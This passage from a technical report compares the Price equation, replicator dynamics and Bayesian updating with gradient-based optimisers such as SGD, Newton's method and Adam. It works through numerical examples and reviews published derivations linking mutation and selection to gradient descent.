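The formula so far describes the average of a population. To extend it to algorithms that train a single network, Frank lets the population cluster ever more tightly around its mean, so that the regression slopes approach ordinary gradients. He also notes that the next mean can be calculated from $M$, $f$, $b$ and $\xi$ without the shares, and concludes that it doesn't matter whether $M$ comes from a population. A covariance matrix is one possible metric, and an engineer may choose another.

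That is a substitution, because the limit alone does not lead to gradient descent. If the parameter lists have variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, $Mf$ is approximately $\sigma^2$ times the gradient, and it shrinks to zero as the population contracts to a point. To get gradient descent, someone has to replace $\sigma^2$ with a step size that stays positive when there is no variation left. (Models that keep a small spread and derive gradient steps from it are a different kind of result, because they describe real populations of networks.)

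The argument about what is needed to calculate the next mean also applies to only one step. In the four-individual example, selection reduces the trait's variance from 0.25 to 0.22, so the second step needs a new $M$. In general, the new variance depends on more than the mean and variance of the old distribution. In a population, the new distribution determines this value, but a training algorithm needs a rule for setting $M$.

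With $f$ equal to minus the gradient of the loss, several familiar algorithms fit the formula.

| Rule | Metric $M$ | Bias $b$ | Source of $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Covariance matrix of traits | Changes in transmission | Variation in a population |
| Gradient descent | Step size, equal in all directions | None | The engineer |
| Newton's method | Inverse of the loss's second-derivative matrix | None | Curvature at one point |
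| Momentum | Fixed step size | A fraction of the previous movement | The engineer |
| Adam | Smaller steps where recent slopes were large | Rescaled past slopes | Slopes at earlier steps |

Newton's method shows how much the meaning of $M$ changes. In the earlier example of parts A and B, the loss was $\tfrac12(1-a-b)^2 + \tfrac12(1-b)^2$ and the sizes started at $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. The force there is 0 on A and 1 on B. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 therefore leaves A alone and raises B to 0.1. Newton's method uses

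$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which lowers A by 1 and raises B by 1, and so reaches the best solution in a single step. In a biological population, the −1 off the diagonal would mean that individuals with more of A tend to have less of B. Here there is one A and one B, and the −1 comes from the way their outputs overlap on the first training example.

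Adam, the most widely used of these methods for training neural networks, keeps running averages of each parameter's slope and of its square, and divides the average slope by the square root of the average square. If one weight has a steady slope of 1 and another has a steady slope of 0.01, gradient descent moves the first weight a hundred times as far, while Adam moves both about equally. Frank notes that Adam's metric reflects the size and noisiness of recent slopes instead of curvature. He regards Adam's record of past positions as a substitute for a population, and he says something similar about stochastic gradient descent, in which random batches of data make a network wander over many parameter settings. The members of such a "population" are one network at different times, so they never hold shares of a population at the same time.

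The labels in the formula are partly conventional. Frank puts ordinary momentum into $\gamma$, the part of the bias unrelated to performance, but puts Adam's momentum into $C\beta$, the part related to performance. Weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero, counts as bias when it is added to the update and as force when an equivalent penalty is added to the loss, even though gradient descent takes the same steps either way. Because $\gamma$ can be anything, the formula also fits rules that make the network worse. For example, gradient ascent on the loss has the usual force and metric, plus a bias of $2\eta\nabla L$. Since the formula can fit any algorithm, a good fit is not evidence that an algorithm works by selection.

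### A covariance-like formula for one network

There is also a more direct counterpart of the selection term for a single network. Let $z(\theta)$ be any smooth property of the network, such as its output on one example or the probability that it takes a certain action. Under gradient flow, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \nabla z \cdot \frac{d\theta}{dt} = \nabla z \cdot (-\nabla L).$$

Under gradient flow, a property of a network rises when its gradient points in roughly the same direction as the negative gradient of the loss. A similar equation in biology multiplies the gradient of a trait by the covariance matrix of the genes and the gradient of fitness. For a network, the identity matrix replaces the covariance matrix under gradient flow, and the training rule's matrix $M$ replaces it under other rules.

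The formula explains a side effect in the example of parts A and B. The network's output on the first training example is $a + b$, which starts at the correct value of 1. Its gradient is (1, 1), and minus the gradient of the loss is (0, 1), so the output begins to rise at rate 1. It peaks at about 1.27 shortly before time 1 and then returns towards 1. The output rises because B grows, which corrects the second example. Animal breeders see the same kind of side effect when selection for one trait changes another that shares its genes.

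The comparison with covariance fails when $z$ is the quantity that training improves, such as the probability $p$ of the better of two actions. As with the softmax scores earlier, gradient ascent raises $p$ in proportion to $[p(1-p)]^2$. Under the replicator equation, $p$ rises in proportion to $p(1-p)$, the variance of an indicator that equals 1 for the better type and 0 otherwise. The squared length of the gradient takes the place of this variance, but it measures how strongly one network's behaviour responds to its parameters, not how much individuals differ.

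The dot product corresponds to a true covariance in an imaginary population made up of many copies of the network. Every weight of every copy is changed independently by a small random amount with variance $\sigma^2$. Across the copies, the covariance between $z$ and $-L$ is approximately $\sigma^2\,\nabla z\cdot(-\nabla L)$. The members of this population are whole networks, so even if $z$ describes a single neuron, that neuron is not a competitor with its own share of the population.

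### Dividing one change among several groupings

Biologists often apply the Price equation to populations that are divided into groups. The selection term then splits again:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,z) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}(W_j, Z_j)}_{\text{between groups}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}_j\bigl[\mathrm{Cov}_j(w,z)\bigr]}_{\text{within groups}} .$$

Here $W_j$ and $Z_j$ are the average fitness and trait of group $j$, $\mathrm{Cov}_j$ is the covariance among its members, and larger groups get more weight.

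This split was originally used to explain altruism. Suppose one group of four has three cooperators and another group of four has one. An individual's fitness is 1 plus 4 times the fraction of cooperators in its group, minus 0.5 if it cooperates. Cooperators have lower fitness than non-cooperators in both groups, with 3.5 against 4 in the first and 1.5 against 2 in the second. Their share falls within each group but rises from 0.50 to 0.55 in the whole population, because the more cooperative group has almost twice as many offspring. The between-group term is about +0.08 and the within-group term about −0.03.

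The split between selection among groups and selection within them depends on where someone draws the group boundaries. With the boundaries used here, the numbers seem to show selection acting in opposite directions at the two levels. A network could be read in a similar way, with heads or circuits as the groups and the weights inside them as the members, but that reading would also depend on the boundaries chosen. The table applies the split to the four individuals from before, whose traits are 1, 1, 0 and 0 and whose fitnesses are 2, 2, 1 and 1.

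| Grouping by trait | Between groups | Within groups | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 1} and {0, 0} | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |
| {1, 0} and {1, 0} | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| {1} and {1, 0, 0} | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The individuals, their fitnesses and the total change are the same in every row. Each individual's fitness depends only on its own trait, not on its group. Yet the first grouping attributes all of the change to selection between groups, and the second attributes none.

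In *Beyond formal equivalence*, a review of 94 studies of group selection, Martins and Nomura (2026) stress that the between-group and within-group terms do not by themselves identify the level at which selection acts. When individual differences alone make some groups fitter, the between-group term includes the result of selection on individuals. An alternative, *contextual analysis*, simultaneously estimates how an individual's own trait and its group's average trait affect its fitness. It correctly finds no group effect for the uneven grouping in the last row, but it cannot separate the two effects for the other two groupings. In the first, each individual's trait equals its group's average, and in the second, the group averages do not vary.

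Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, objects to contextual analysis as an account of group selection because it still takes the individual as the unit of selection and individual fitness as the target. Gardner argues that the between-group term properly defines selection between groups because it treats each group as a unit with its own trait and fitness. Under that definition, the first grouping does involve group selection, but calling it that leaves open whether groups affect their members.

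Dividing a network into parts requires the same choice of boundaries. The learned division of a small language model described earlier produced pieces that typically spanned several attention heads. Even if a researcher could give every weight a share, a trait and a fitness, grouping the weights by head or by learned piece could give different amounts of "selection between parts" for the same training run. A claim that training selects mainly between heads would therefore need evidence that heads are the right groups, for example from experiments that change one head and measure the effect on the others.

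Frank extends his law to nested levels and also applies it to single networks. In the look-ahead optimiser, ordinary training takes several fast steps, and then a slower rule moves a stored copy of the weights part of the way towards the result. Frank compares the fast steps to selection within groups and the slow adjustment to selection between groups. However, the two levels in this optimiser are two speeds of updating one network, and the Price equation's selection term is zero at any level with only one member because covariance requires variation among members.

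### Is the equation only a tautology?

The Price equation holds for any change in any average because it comes from rearranging a definition. Critics conclude that it explains nothing. Frank (2012) quotes Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield, who called it "the mathematical equivalent of a tautology". Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer saying that his team will win the next match "by scoring more goals than the other team".

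The more technical criticism is that the Price equation's slopes can misrepresent how fitness depends on a trait. Van Veelen, in *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (2025), simulated a population with 2,500 parents at each trait value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Offspring were identical to their parents, and a parent with trait $p$ had $1 + p^2$ offspring on average. Fitness therefore had no linear term, yet the Price equation balanced exactly with a straight line of slope 0.984. The slope also depends on the distribution of traits in the population. Under the same fitness rule, it would be about 0.4 if the parents' traits were spread symmetrically around 0.2.

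Van Veelen shows that every statistical model of fitness with a constant and a linear term has its own Price-like identity. One such model adds a term in $p^2$, and in the simulation it recovered coefficients of 0.040 and 0.944, close to the true 0 and 1. These identities are all equally general, so generality is no reason to prefer one. Van Veelen proposes using ordinary statistics to choose a model that fits, then checking that its coefficients stay constant as the population changes. *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim* more harshly accuses users of the Price equation of treating every model as linear, whether or not it is. According to *The problem with the price equation* (2020), failing to see this has done real damage to research on social evolution.

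Gardner replies that the equation does not assume a straight-line relationship between trait and fitness. The slope multiplied by the variance gives the correct selection term however badly the line fits. This is true and compatible with van Veelen's result. The line gives the right change in the average for the current population, but its slope need not measure the effect of the trait and may not apply to the next generation.

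Gradient descent largely avoids this problem because it recalculates the slopes at every step. The slopes also have a clear causal meaning: each is the rate at which the loss would change if one weight moved slightly and the rest stayed put. But over a finite step, these separate effects do not add up to the actual change in loss. In the two-weight network, multiplying each slope by the distance its weight moved and summing the results predicts that the loss will fall by 24, but it falls by 15, from 16 to 1.

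Frank agrees that the equation is a tautology. When it is used only to describe a change, he writes, it takes the old and new shares as given and defines fitness as their ratio, so it is always true. It becomes informative when fitness comes from another source. An analyst who assigns fitnesses of 3, 0 and 0 after looking into the apple buyer's basket can't predict anything with the equation, but one who already knows that this customer always buys the best apple can use it to predict how much the average quality will rise.

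Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, treats the Price equation as the product rule of calculus applied to finite changes. Economists use the same algebra to split a wage gap into a part that comes from differences in education and a part that comes from different pay for the same education, and they look for discrimination in the second part. Frank says that causal meaning enters only when someone treats the coefficients as effects and chooses a what-if comparison. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, likewise argue that the equation's terms can be read causally only under substantive assumptions about causes, which a causal model can represent.

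The sizes of the selection and transmission terms depend on the choice of comparison. Suppose the customer bruises only the apple she buys. Price's split gives +0.40 for selection and −0.05 for transmission. It is equally valid to weight the changes in quality by the old shares and the changes in share by the new qualities, which gives +0.37 for selection and −0.02 for transmission. The total is the same, but the two splits make different comparisons with what would have happened otherwise.

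Gardner values the Price equation as a definition of selection, not as a prediction. He points out that "by scoring more goals" is exactly the right answer for a child who has never seen football and asks how a team wins. His best evidence is a long dispute over altruism. One side explained it by *kin selection*, in which helpers benefit relatives who carry the same genes, and the other by selection between groups. The Price equation shows that both sides were dividing the same selection term in different ways. Martins and Nomura accept that such translations can hold under stated assumptions, but deny that a formal translation settles which process is at work or which explanation is better.

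Part of the defence of the Price equation is practical, because it can organise measurements from fields without genes. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, for example, applies it to changes in songs. Mann extends the equation to traits that are not numbers. If a child picks only the red balls from a bin of red, green and blue ones, the child has selected for colour, but there is no average colour to track, so Mann's version tracks the distribution of colours. This version could suit a learner that chooses among distinct strategies, provided that each strategy has a measurable share.

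Gardner's definition of selection can also be used to test claims about learning. He writes that all selection can be expressed as a covariance, but that some covariances are not selection. One of the two quantities must be a growth factor, which multiplies an old proportion to give a new one. Competition for scarce resources is not necessary, since lineages that grow freely at different rates also undergo selection. Hypotheses under Bayes' rule and options under multiplicative weights meet the definition. The slope of a loss with respect to a weight does not, because gradient descent subtracts it from the weight instead of multiplying a proportion by it. Frank's law covers gradient descent only after he replaces the covariance matrix with a chosen metric, and the resulting formula no longer contains the growth factors that Gardner's definition requires.

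## Gradient steps from selection or inference over whole networks

Frank derives gradient descent by replacing a population's covariance matrix with a step size that an engineer chooses. Other derivations don't need this replacement. They start with whole networks that mutate and compete, or with a probability distribution over whole networks, and show that selection or inference moves the weights along the gradient.

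### One parent and one mutant

In the simplest model, a parent network splits into an exact copy and a mutant, and only one of the two survives. The mutant's weights differ from the parent's by small random amounts $\varepsilon$. Let $f$ be a score such as minus the loss. A small mutation changes the score by about $\varepsilon\cdot\nabla f$, so if survival depends smoothly on the difference in score, the mutant survives with probability

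$$\tfrac12 + k\,\varepsilon\cdot\nabla f,$$

where $k$ measures how strongly survival depends on the score. If the copy survives instead, the weights stay as they were. Suppose that each weight mutates independently with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The average change in the weights is then

$$\mathrm{E}\bigl[\varepsilon\,(\tfrac12 + k\,\varepsilon\cdot\nabla f)\bigr] = k\sigma^2\,\nabla f .$$

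The ½ cancels out because every mutation is as likely as its opposite. The remaining term is a gradient step with step size $k\sigma^2$, even though the process never computes a gradient.

For example, in the two-weight network from the start of this report, the slopes of the loss are 8 and 16 when both weights are 1. Suppose each weight mutates up or down by 0.01 and the mutant survives with probability $1/(1+e^{\Delta L})$, where $\Delta L$ is the change in loss. For this survival rule, $k$ is ¼.

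| Change in $w_1$ | Change in $w_2$ | Change in loss | Mutant survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.24 | 44% |
| +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.08 | 52% |
| −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.08 | 48% |
| −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.24 | 56% |

Averaged over the four mutations, $w_1$ changes by −0.0002 and $w_2$ by −0.0004, in the same ratio as the slopes. The individual steps are 25 to 50 times as large as these averages, and they often go the wrong way because even the worst mutation survives 44% of the time. The steady trend in $w_2$ takes about 300 generations to become as large as the random movement, and the trend in $w_1$ takes over a thousand.

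The result rests on six assumptions, none of which is wholly true of living populations.

| Assumption | Without it |
|---|---|
| The score depends only on the individual | Fitness may change with the population, as in the sex ratio |
| The genome is a fixed-length list of continuous numbers | With discrete letters, there is no gradient to follow |
| Mutations favour no direction | The average step tilts towards the directions that mutate most |
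| Mutations are extremely small | Curvature affects survival as well as slope |
| The population has one or two members | Several mutants may compete at once |
| Individuals do not exchange or recombine genes | Different parts of a genome may have different ancestors |

The model can be extended to larger populations in two ways. If mutations are rare, each one either spreads to the whole population or disappears before the next arises, so the same algebra applies with the chance of spreading in place of the chance of survival. If mutations are more frequent, the result can still hold with recombination. In a population that mixes thoroughly, extremely small mutations spread or disappear almost independently of one another, and the sum of those that spread still follows the gradient on average.

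Both extensions leave out the formation of new species, fitness that depends on the rest of the population, and conflict within a genome. These omissions matter for any comparison with networks. For example, meiotic drive requires a gene that can spread while lowering the organism's fitness. The model has no such gene, so it cannot be evidence that training produces a similar conflict.

### Noise that differs from minibatch noise

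Mutation produces a different kind of noise from *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), where the noise comes from computing each step on a small random batch of examples, called a *minibatch*.

Suppose a network's output is $w_1 + w_2$, both weights are zero, and the two training examples have targets 1 and −1. The gradient over both examples is zero. A minibatch containing only the first example raises both weights equally, and one containing only the second lowers both equally. SGD never raises one weight while lowering the other, but random mutation does this half the time.

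A changing environment could make the random steps of selection correlated too, if the example that determines survival changes over time but stays the same for several mutations in a row. If a new example is drawn for every mutation, the effects of the two examples on survival average out, and the accepted steps remain uncorrelated to leading order.

The step size also depends on the survival rule. With the smooth rule used above, the average step is proportional to the gradient, as in gradient descent. If the fitter network always survives, the average step has the same length on steep and gentle slopes. Selection then differs from plain gradient descent, but this difference alone does not rule it out as a gradient method, because some popular optimisers also rescale their steps.

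The vocabulary also differs, because $f$ in this model is a score that influences survival, not a growth factor. The last column of the table above is the quantity closest to biological fitness.

When mutations favour no direction and are too small to be affected by curvature, the average step can only follow the gradient. The result therefore supports conclusions that depend only on the average direction of change, but not those that depend on the noise, such as which of several good solutions SGD tends to find.

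### Accepting and rejecting mutations

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved a similar result and tested it on neural networks. They adapted a method that physicists use to simulate particles. At each step, a random mutation changes every weight of a single network. If the loss does not rise, the mutation stays. If the loss rises by $\Delta L$, the mutation stays with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta L}$, where a larger $\beta$ makes the rule stricter. As the mutations shrink, the weights follow

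$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,\nabla L(\theta) + \text{noise},$$

with noise of variance $\sigma^2$ per step in each weight. If the rule rejects every mutation that raises the loss, the average step still points down the gradient, but its length is always $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$. The proof applies to any network architecture and needs no population beyond the current network and its latest mutant.

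For the first test, the team trained a network with 30 hidden neurons and 90 weights to reproduce a sine wave, accepting only mutations that did not raise the loss. Individual runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, and the average of 1,000 runs followed it closely, though the largest weights differed somewhat. By the time the team compared all the weights, gradient descent had taken a million very small steps, and each evolving network had gone through ten million mutations. A deeper network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters gave similar results when the team averaged 100 runs. Evolution no longer matched gradient descent when the mutations were larger.

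A third test allowed some harmful mutations, with $\beta = 1{,}000$ and 256 hidden neurons. Single runs now looked little like gradient descent, although the average of 1,000 runs still resembled it.

Whitelam and colleagues conclude that, averaged over many runs, this kind of evolution is equivalent to gradient descent when mutations are small. For finite $\beta$, this also requires that the loss be quadratic or that the networks in different runs stay close together. Otherwise, the average of the networks' gradients does not equal the gradient at the average network. Smaller mutations do not keep the networks together, because reducing $\sigma^2$ slows the downhill drift and the random spreading by the same factor.

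For a single weight $w$, the loss $(w^2-1)^2$ has minima at 1 and −1. Gradient descent from 0.1 goes to 1 and stays there. Under the mutation rule with a finite $\beta$, each run eventually crosses from one minimum to the other and back, so the average weight over many runs tends to zero, where the loss is higher than at either minimum. A larger $\beta$ delays the crossings.

### Keeping the best of many mutants

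*Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) starts from the Gillespie-Orr model of adaptation in population genetics, in which selection is strong and beneficial mutations are rare enough to spread one at a time. The corresponding algorithm tries random changes to a network's parameters, scores each change separately and keeps the best. This excludes methods that average the results of several trials.

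In the main theorem, $N$ mutants are drawn from a small region around the current parameters and scored on the same minibatch. As $N$ grows and the region shrinks, the expected distance between the best mutant and the parameters after the next SGD step goes to zero. Because the mutants share a minibatch, this model reproduces minibatch noise, unlike the one-mutant model.

The proof wrongly assumes that a mutant with a better score is always closer to the SGD step, but its conclusion still holds. Suppose the search region is a disc of radius 1 and the SGD step leads to the point (1, 0). A mutant at (0.6, 0.8) scores better than one at (0.5, 0) because it lies further along the gradient, but it is further from (1, 0). With enough mutants, however, some land very close to (1, 0), and any mutant that scores better than those must also be close to it. The theorem also requires the radius of the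 search region to equal the learning rate times the length of the gradient. If the radius is fixed, the best mutant always moves the same distance and no longer matches the SGD step.

The number of mutants required is a bigger obstacle. Kucharavy and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a random direction lies within a given angle of the gradient. A step within 60 degrees achieves at least half the improvement of a gradient step of the same length. The chance of drawing such a step is 33% with two parameters, 6% with ten, and about 1 in 20 million with a hundred. A large network would therefore need far too many mutants to approximate the limit of infinitely many. The accept-or-reject rule avoids this difficulty because no single mutation has to point along the gradient, and a slight bias towards the gradient accumulates over many steps.

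Kucharavy and colleagues tested their algorithms on recognising handwritten digits and used the correspondence to apply an idea from evolutionary theory to neural networks. Many researchers believe that networks generalise better when they settle in flat regions of the loss, where small changes in the weights barely increase it. Kucharavy and colleagues suggest that flatness has more to do with how many redundant ways a network has of recognising the same feature. A limit theorem about single update steps cannot establish this, so it needs experimental support.

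### A large asexual population

*Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) derives a wider range of optimisers from an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Each genotype is a list of continuous numbers, like a network's parameters. Each generation follows the replicator-mutator equation, with Gaussian mutations of variance $\mu^2$. Fitness may change between generations but does not depend on the genotypes' shares of the population, and its logarithm corresponds to minus the loss. A random environment shared by every member of a generation can represent a minibatch.

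With these assumptions, we can divide the population into groups, follow each group separately and add the results without error, provided each group's weight grows with its average fitness. Grimmer uses this to reconcile two rival views in population genetics. R. A. Fisher emphasised steady selection in one large population, while Sewall Wright emphasised small groups that drift at random. In the asexual model, Wright's drifting groups add up exactly to Fisher's predictable population.

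Now follow one narrow Gaussian group with mean $\theta$ and covariance matrix $V$. As in the Lande equation, selection moves the mean by about

$$V\,\nabla\log(\text{fitness}),$$

so the spread of the group acts as the learning rate. Suppose that a single weight has mean 1 and variance 0.1, and that the loss is $\tfrac12 w^2$. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 would move the weight to 0.9. Selection moves the mean to 0.909 and reduces the variance to 0.091. The small difference from gradient descent comes from the curvature of the loss, and the exact formula is a version of Newton's method. Bayes' rule gives the same mean and variance if the starting group is a prior and someone then observes the value 0 with an error variance of 1.

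Mutation makes the group spread out again. With $\mu^2 = 0.02$, the variance rises to 0.111. To keep the learning rate at 0.1, the modeller must follow a smaller subgroup with variance 0.1, chosen at random. The mean of this subgroup differs from 0.909 by a random amount with variance 0.011, and this random shift is Grimmer's version of genetic drift. For small learning rates, the variance of the shift is

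$$W = \mu^2 I - (V' - V),$$

where $V'$ is the covariance that the modeller wants in the next generation and $I$ is the identity matrix. If the learning rate falls, the noise must increase. For a learning rate of $c/t$ at step $t$, the variance of the noise is $\mu^2 + c/(t^2+t)$. A learning rate cannot rise by more than $\mu^2$ in one generation, because only mutation can widen the group.

The choice of $V$ determines the optimiser. If $V$ is the same in every direction, the update is SGD with added noise. If $V$ follows the curvature of the loss, the update approximates Newton's method, and other choices approximate the natural gradient. The modeller must choose $V$ before seeing the slope at the current point, so optimisers that rescale each weight's step by its recent slopes must leave out the latest slope.

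Adam still does not fit after that change, because its momentum can move the weights when the current gradient is zero, while a population on a flat fitness landscape has no selection to move it. Grimmer replaces the momentum with extra variance along the direction of past gradients, which strengthens the response to current selection but cannot cause movement by itself.

The paper's only test uses the Rosenbrock function, not a neural network. The function is a standard problem with two parameters and a narrow, curving ridge. Sharp curvature across the ridge forces plain gradient ascent to use a learning rate of 0.000003, while mutation adds variance of 0.0001 per step, so its path is almost a random walk. Adam and the modified Adam both solve the problem, but the modification is large. It multiplies Adam's momentum by a factor, and a factor of 1 would leave the momentum unchanged. In the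 test the factor had a mean of 0.91 and a standard deviation of 28.

Grimmer describes the resulting algorithms as faithful simulations of evolution. This is true of a full collection of correctly weighted lineages, but it implies little about any one optimiser. By the same standard, a lineage with $V=0$ is also faithful, and it moves entirely at random because selection then acts only between lineages. Under the population model, Newton's method and a random walk can therefore describe the same evolutionary process, and the person running the simulation chooses between them. An engineer who trains one network with SGD usually adds no drift noise and keeps no weights for other lineages.

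*Geometric framework for biological evolution* (Vanchurin, 2026) treats the covariance matrix as a measurable property of the population, not the modeller's choice. In this framework, evolution always climbs a gradient, but the algorithm it resembles depends on how the population's covariance relates to the noise in selection. One relation corresponds to SGD, another to the natural gradient, and an intermediate one to optimisers like Adam. Biologists have extensive data on genetic covariance, but according to Vanchurin nobody has directly measured the noise, so which of these algorithms evolution resembles is still an open empirical question.

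### The natural gradient as a best fit

A population of networks can have a distribution too complicated for any computer to store. One solution is to approximate it with a distribution from a simple family, such as the Gaussians, and update only the few numbers that specify that distribution. The replicator equation usually moves the population outside the family, so the update must be approximate.

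Raab, de Alfaro and Liu (2022), in *Conjugate Natural Selection*, prove that the natural gradient of the average loss gives the best approximation. At each moment, among all the changes that stay within the family, it has the smallest average squared error in the relative growth rates of the types:

$$\sum_i x_i\left(\frac{1}{x_i}\frac{dx_i}{dt} - (f_i - \bar f)\right)^2 .$$

An example from genetics shows what the approximation preserves and what it loses. Let $p$ be the share of gene variant A, and suppose the genotypes AA, AB and BB must keep their random-mating shares of $p^2$, $2p(1-p)$ and $(1-p)^2$. Initially, $p = 0.5$, and the growth rate is 1 for AA and 0 for AB and BB.

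| Genotype | Share | Rate of change, replicator equation | Rate of change, best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.25 | +0.1875 | +0.125 |
| AB | 0.50 | −0.125 | 0 |
| BB | 0.25 | −0.0625 | −0.125 |

The replicator equation would break the random-mating proportions by producing too many AA individuals. The natural gradient cannot represent this excess, but it gives the right rate of change for $p$, 0.125 in both columns. Raab and colleagues prove more generally that each parameter of the family has a corresponding quantity whose population average changes as it would under the full replicator equation.

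If fitness is a log-likelihood, the natural gradient is also the best approximation to Bayesian updating within the chosen family. The proof requires continuous time and a family that depends smoothly on its parameters. "Best" refers only to the direction of change at each moment, so the approximation can still fit poorly and its errors can grow large over time. For example, a single Gaussian cannot represent a population split between two distant solutions, however well it is updated.

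The paper demonstrates the method on two small problems, neither of which involves training a neural network. In one, the method uses a Gaussian distribution and 40 random samples per step to search for the lowest point of a two-variable function with many local minima. In the other, it tracks the changing variability of a random process.

For a population of networks, the parameters in this theorem describe the distribution of networks, for example their average weights and how widely the weights vary. For a single network that assigns probabilities to several answers, the parameters are the weights and the competing types are the answers. The weights do not compete with one another in either case.

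### Gradient noise and the Bayesian posterior

Other research connects gradient steps directly with Bayesian inference. SGD with a constant step size keeps moving around near a minimum because each minibatch pushes the weights in a slightly different direction. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, proposed using the resulting scatter of the weights as an approximate posterior.

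For one weight, the calculation is short. Let the loss near its minimum have curvature $h$, so that its slope at a distance $w$ from the minimum is $hw$. Let minibatch sampling add a random error with variance $c$ to each slope. The gradient pulls the weight back and the errors push it away, and with a small step size $\eta$ the two balance when the variance of the weight is about

$$\frac{\eta c}{2h}.$$

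If the loss is the average negative log-likelihood over $n$ training examples and the prior is flat, the posterior near the minimum is approximately Gaussian with variance $1/(nh)$. The two variances are equal if the step size is $2/(nc)$.

With several weights, a single step size usually cannot match the posterior in every direction. If the model fits the data well, the random error in the slope is larger in steep directions, with a variance of about $h/B$ for minibatches of $B$ examples. The curvature then cancels, so SGD scatters the weights equally in every direction, with variance $\eta/(2B)$, but the posterior is narrower in steep directions. With 1,000 examples, minibatches of 10 and two directions with curvatures of 10 and 1, the posterior variances are 0.0001 and 0.001. Matching them would require step sizes of 0.002 and 0.02. An engineer could set a different step size for each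 direction, but ordinary SGD uses the same one for all of them.

The mutation rule that Whitelam and colleagues studied is closer to exact sampling. If it runs for long enough and a long-run distribution exists, it visits each setting of the weights in proportion to $e^{-\beta L}$. With $\beta = n$ and the same loss, this is the posterior under a flat prior, and statisticians often sample from posteriors in this way. But for neural networks, a flat prior usually leaves no long-run distribution. When a neuron's output weight is close to zero, its other weights can take almost any value with little effect on the loss, so they can drift without limit. A prior that favours small weights prevents this.

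Directions that hardly affect the loss are also a problem for the SGD calculation, because the variance it gives grows without limit as the curvature $h$ approaches zero. Hennick and De Baerdemacker study this case in *Almost Bayesian* using singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. They treat the late stages of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, in which some regions are harder to reach than others. They conclude that, for reasonable training settings, the local long-run distribution of SGD is effectively a *tempered* posterior, adjusted for how easily training can reach each region. Tempering raises every probability to a fixed power before rescaling. A power of ½, for example, turns odds of 100 to 1 into 10 to 1.

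This result is weaker than the claim that training performs Bayesian inference, because it is local and holds only if a long-run distribution exists. Training often stops well before the weights could have explored every good region, and engineers usually reduce the step size during training, which shrinks the scatter regardless of the posterior's shape. Hennick and De Baerdemacker describe the general relationship between SGD and Bayesian sampling as a long-standing open question.

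### Weights that survive together

In the first example of this section, the mutation that raises $w_1$ and lowers $w_2$ survives 52% of the time. Raising $w_1$ increases the loss, but the change survives because lowering $w_2$ reduces the loss by more. Selection compares complete sets of weights, so a change in one weight has no survival rate of its own.

Averaging a Bayesian posterior over $w_2$ gives the probabilities for $w_1$ alone. These probabilities are divided among different values of $w_1$, not between $w_1$ and $w_2$, so $w_1$ has no share that it could gain from $w_2$. The theorems in this section therefore do not directly show whether one neuron or circuit can spread at another's expense within a single network.

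## Gradient descent that multiplies network weights

Gradient descent updates each network weight by subtraction, but it can change products of weights almost multiplicatively. When a signal passes through two weights in a row, the network multiplies it by both, so only their product, the *effective weight* of the path, affects the output. A gradient step usually changes a large effective weight more than a small one, and in some networks the change is exactly proportional to the effective weight's size. In those networks, each path's share of the total effective weight follows the replicator equation.

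### From squared weights to shares

In the simplest case both weights are the same number $u$, so the effective weight is $w = u^2$. Write $g$ for the slope of the loss with respect to $w$. The slope with respect to $u$ is then $2ug$, so gradient flow gives $du/dt = -2ug$, and

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = 2u\,\frac{du}{dt} = -4u^2 g = -4\,w\,g .$$

A network with several such paths has effective weights $w_i = u_i^2$, which are never negative and add up to some total $W$. Path $i$ grows at the rate $f_i = -4g_i$ per unit of its size. The total grows at the rate $\bar f$ per unit, where $\bar f$ is the average of the $f_i$ weighted by the shares $x_i = w_i/W$. A share changes at the difference between these two rates:

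$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f).$$

This is the continuous replicator equation, with paths as the types and minus four times the slope as fitness. The equivalence is also exact for finite steps. A gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies $u_i$ by $1 - 2\eta g_i$ and so multiplies $w_i$ by $(1 - 2\eta g_i)^2$. The shares therefore follow the discrete replicator equation with $(1 - 2\eta g_i)^2$ as fitness.

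The total $W$ can grow, whereas the shares always sum to one. The slopes depend on both $W$ and the shares, so the shares alone do not determine how the system changes. The shared-loss argument still applies because all the fitnesses come from one loss. That loss falls at the rate $4\sum_i w_i g_i^2$, so no path can grow in a way that raises it.

Suppose a network predicts $w_1 + 0.5\,w_2$, the target is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The prediction falls short of the target by $e = 1 - w_1 - 0.5\,w_2$. The slopes of the loss are $-e$ and $-0.5e$, so the fitnesses are $4e$ and $2e$. Both effective weights start at 0.01.

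| Time | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Share of $w_1$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.485 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.422 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.85 | 0.199 |
| 1.5 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.020 |
| Limit | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0 |

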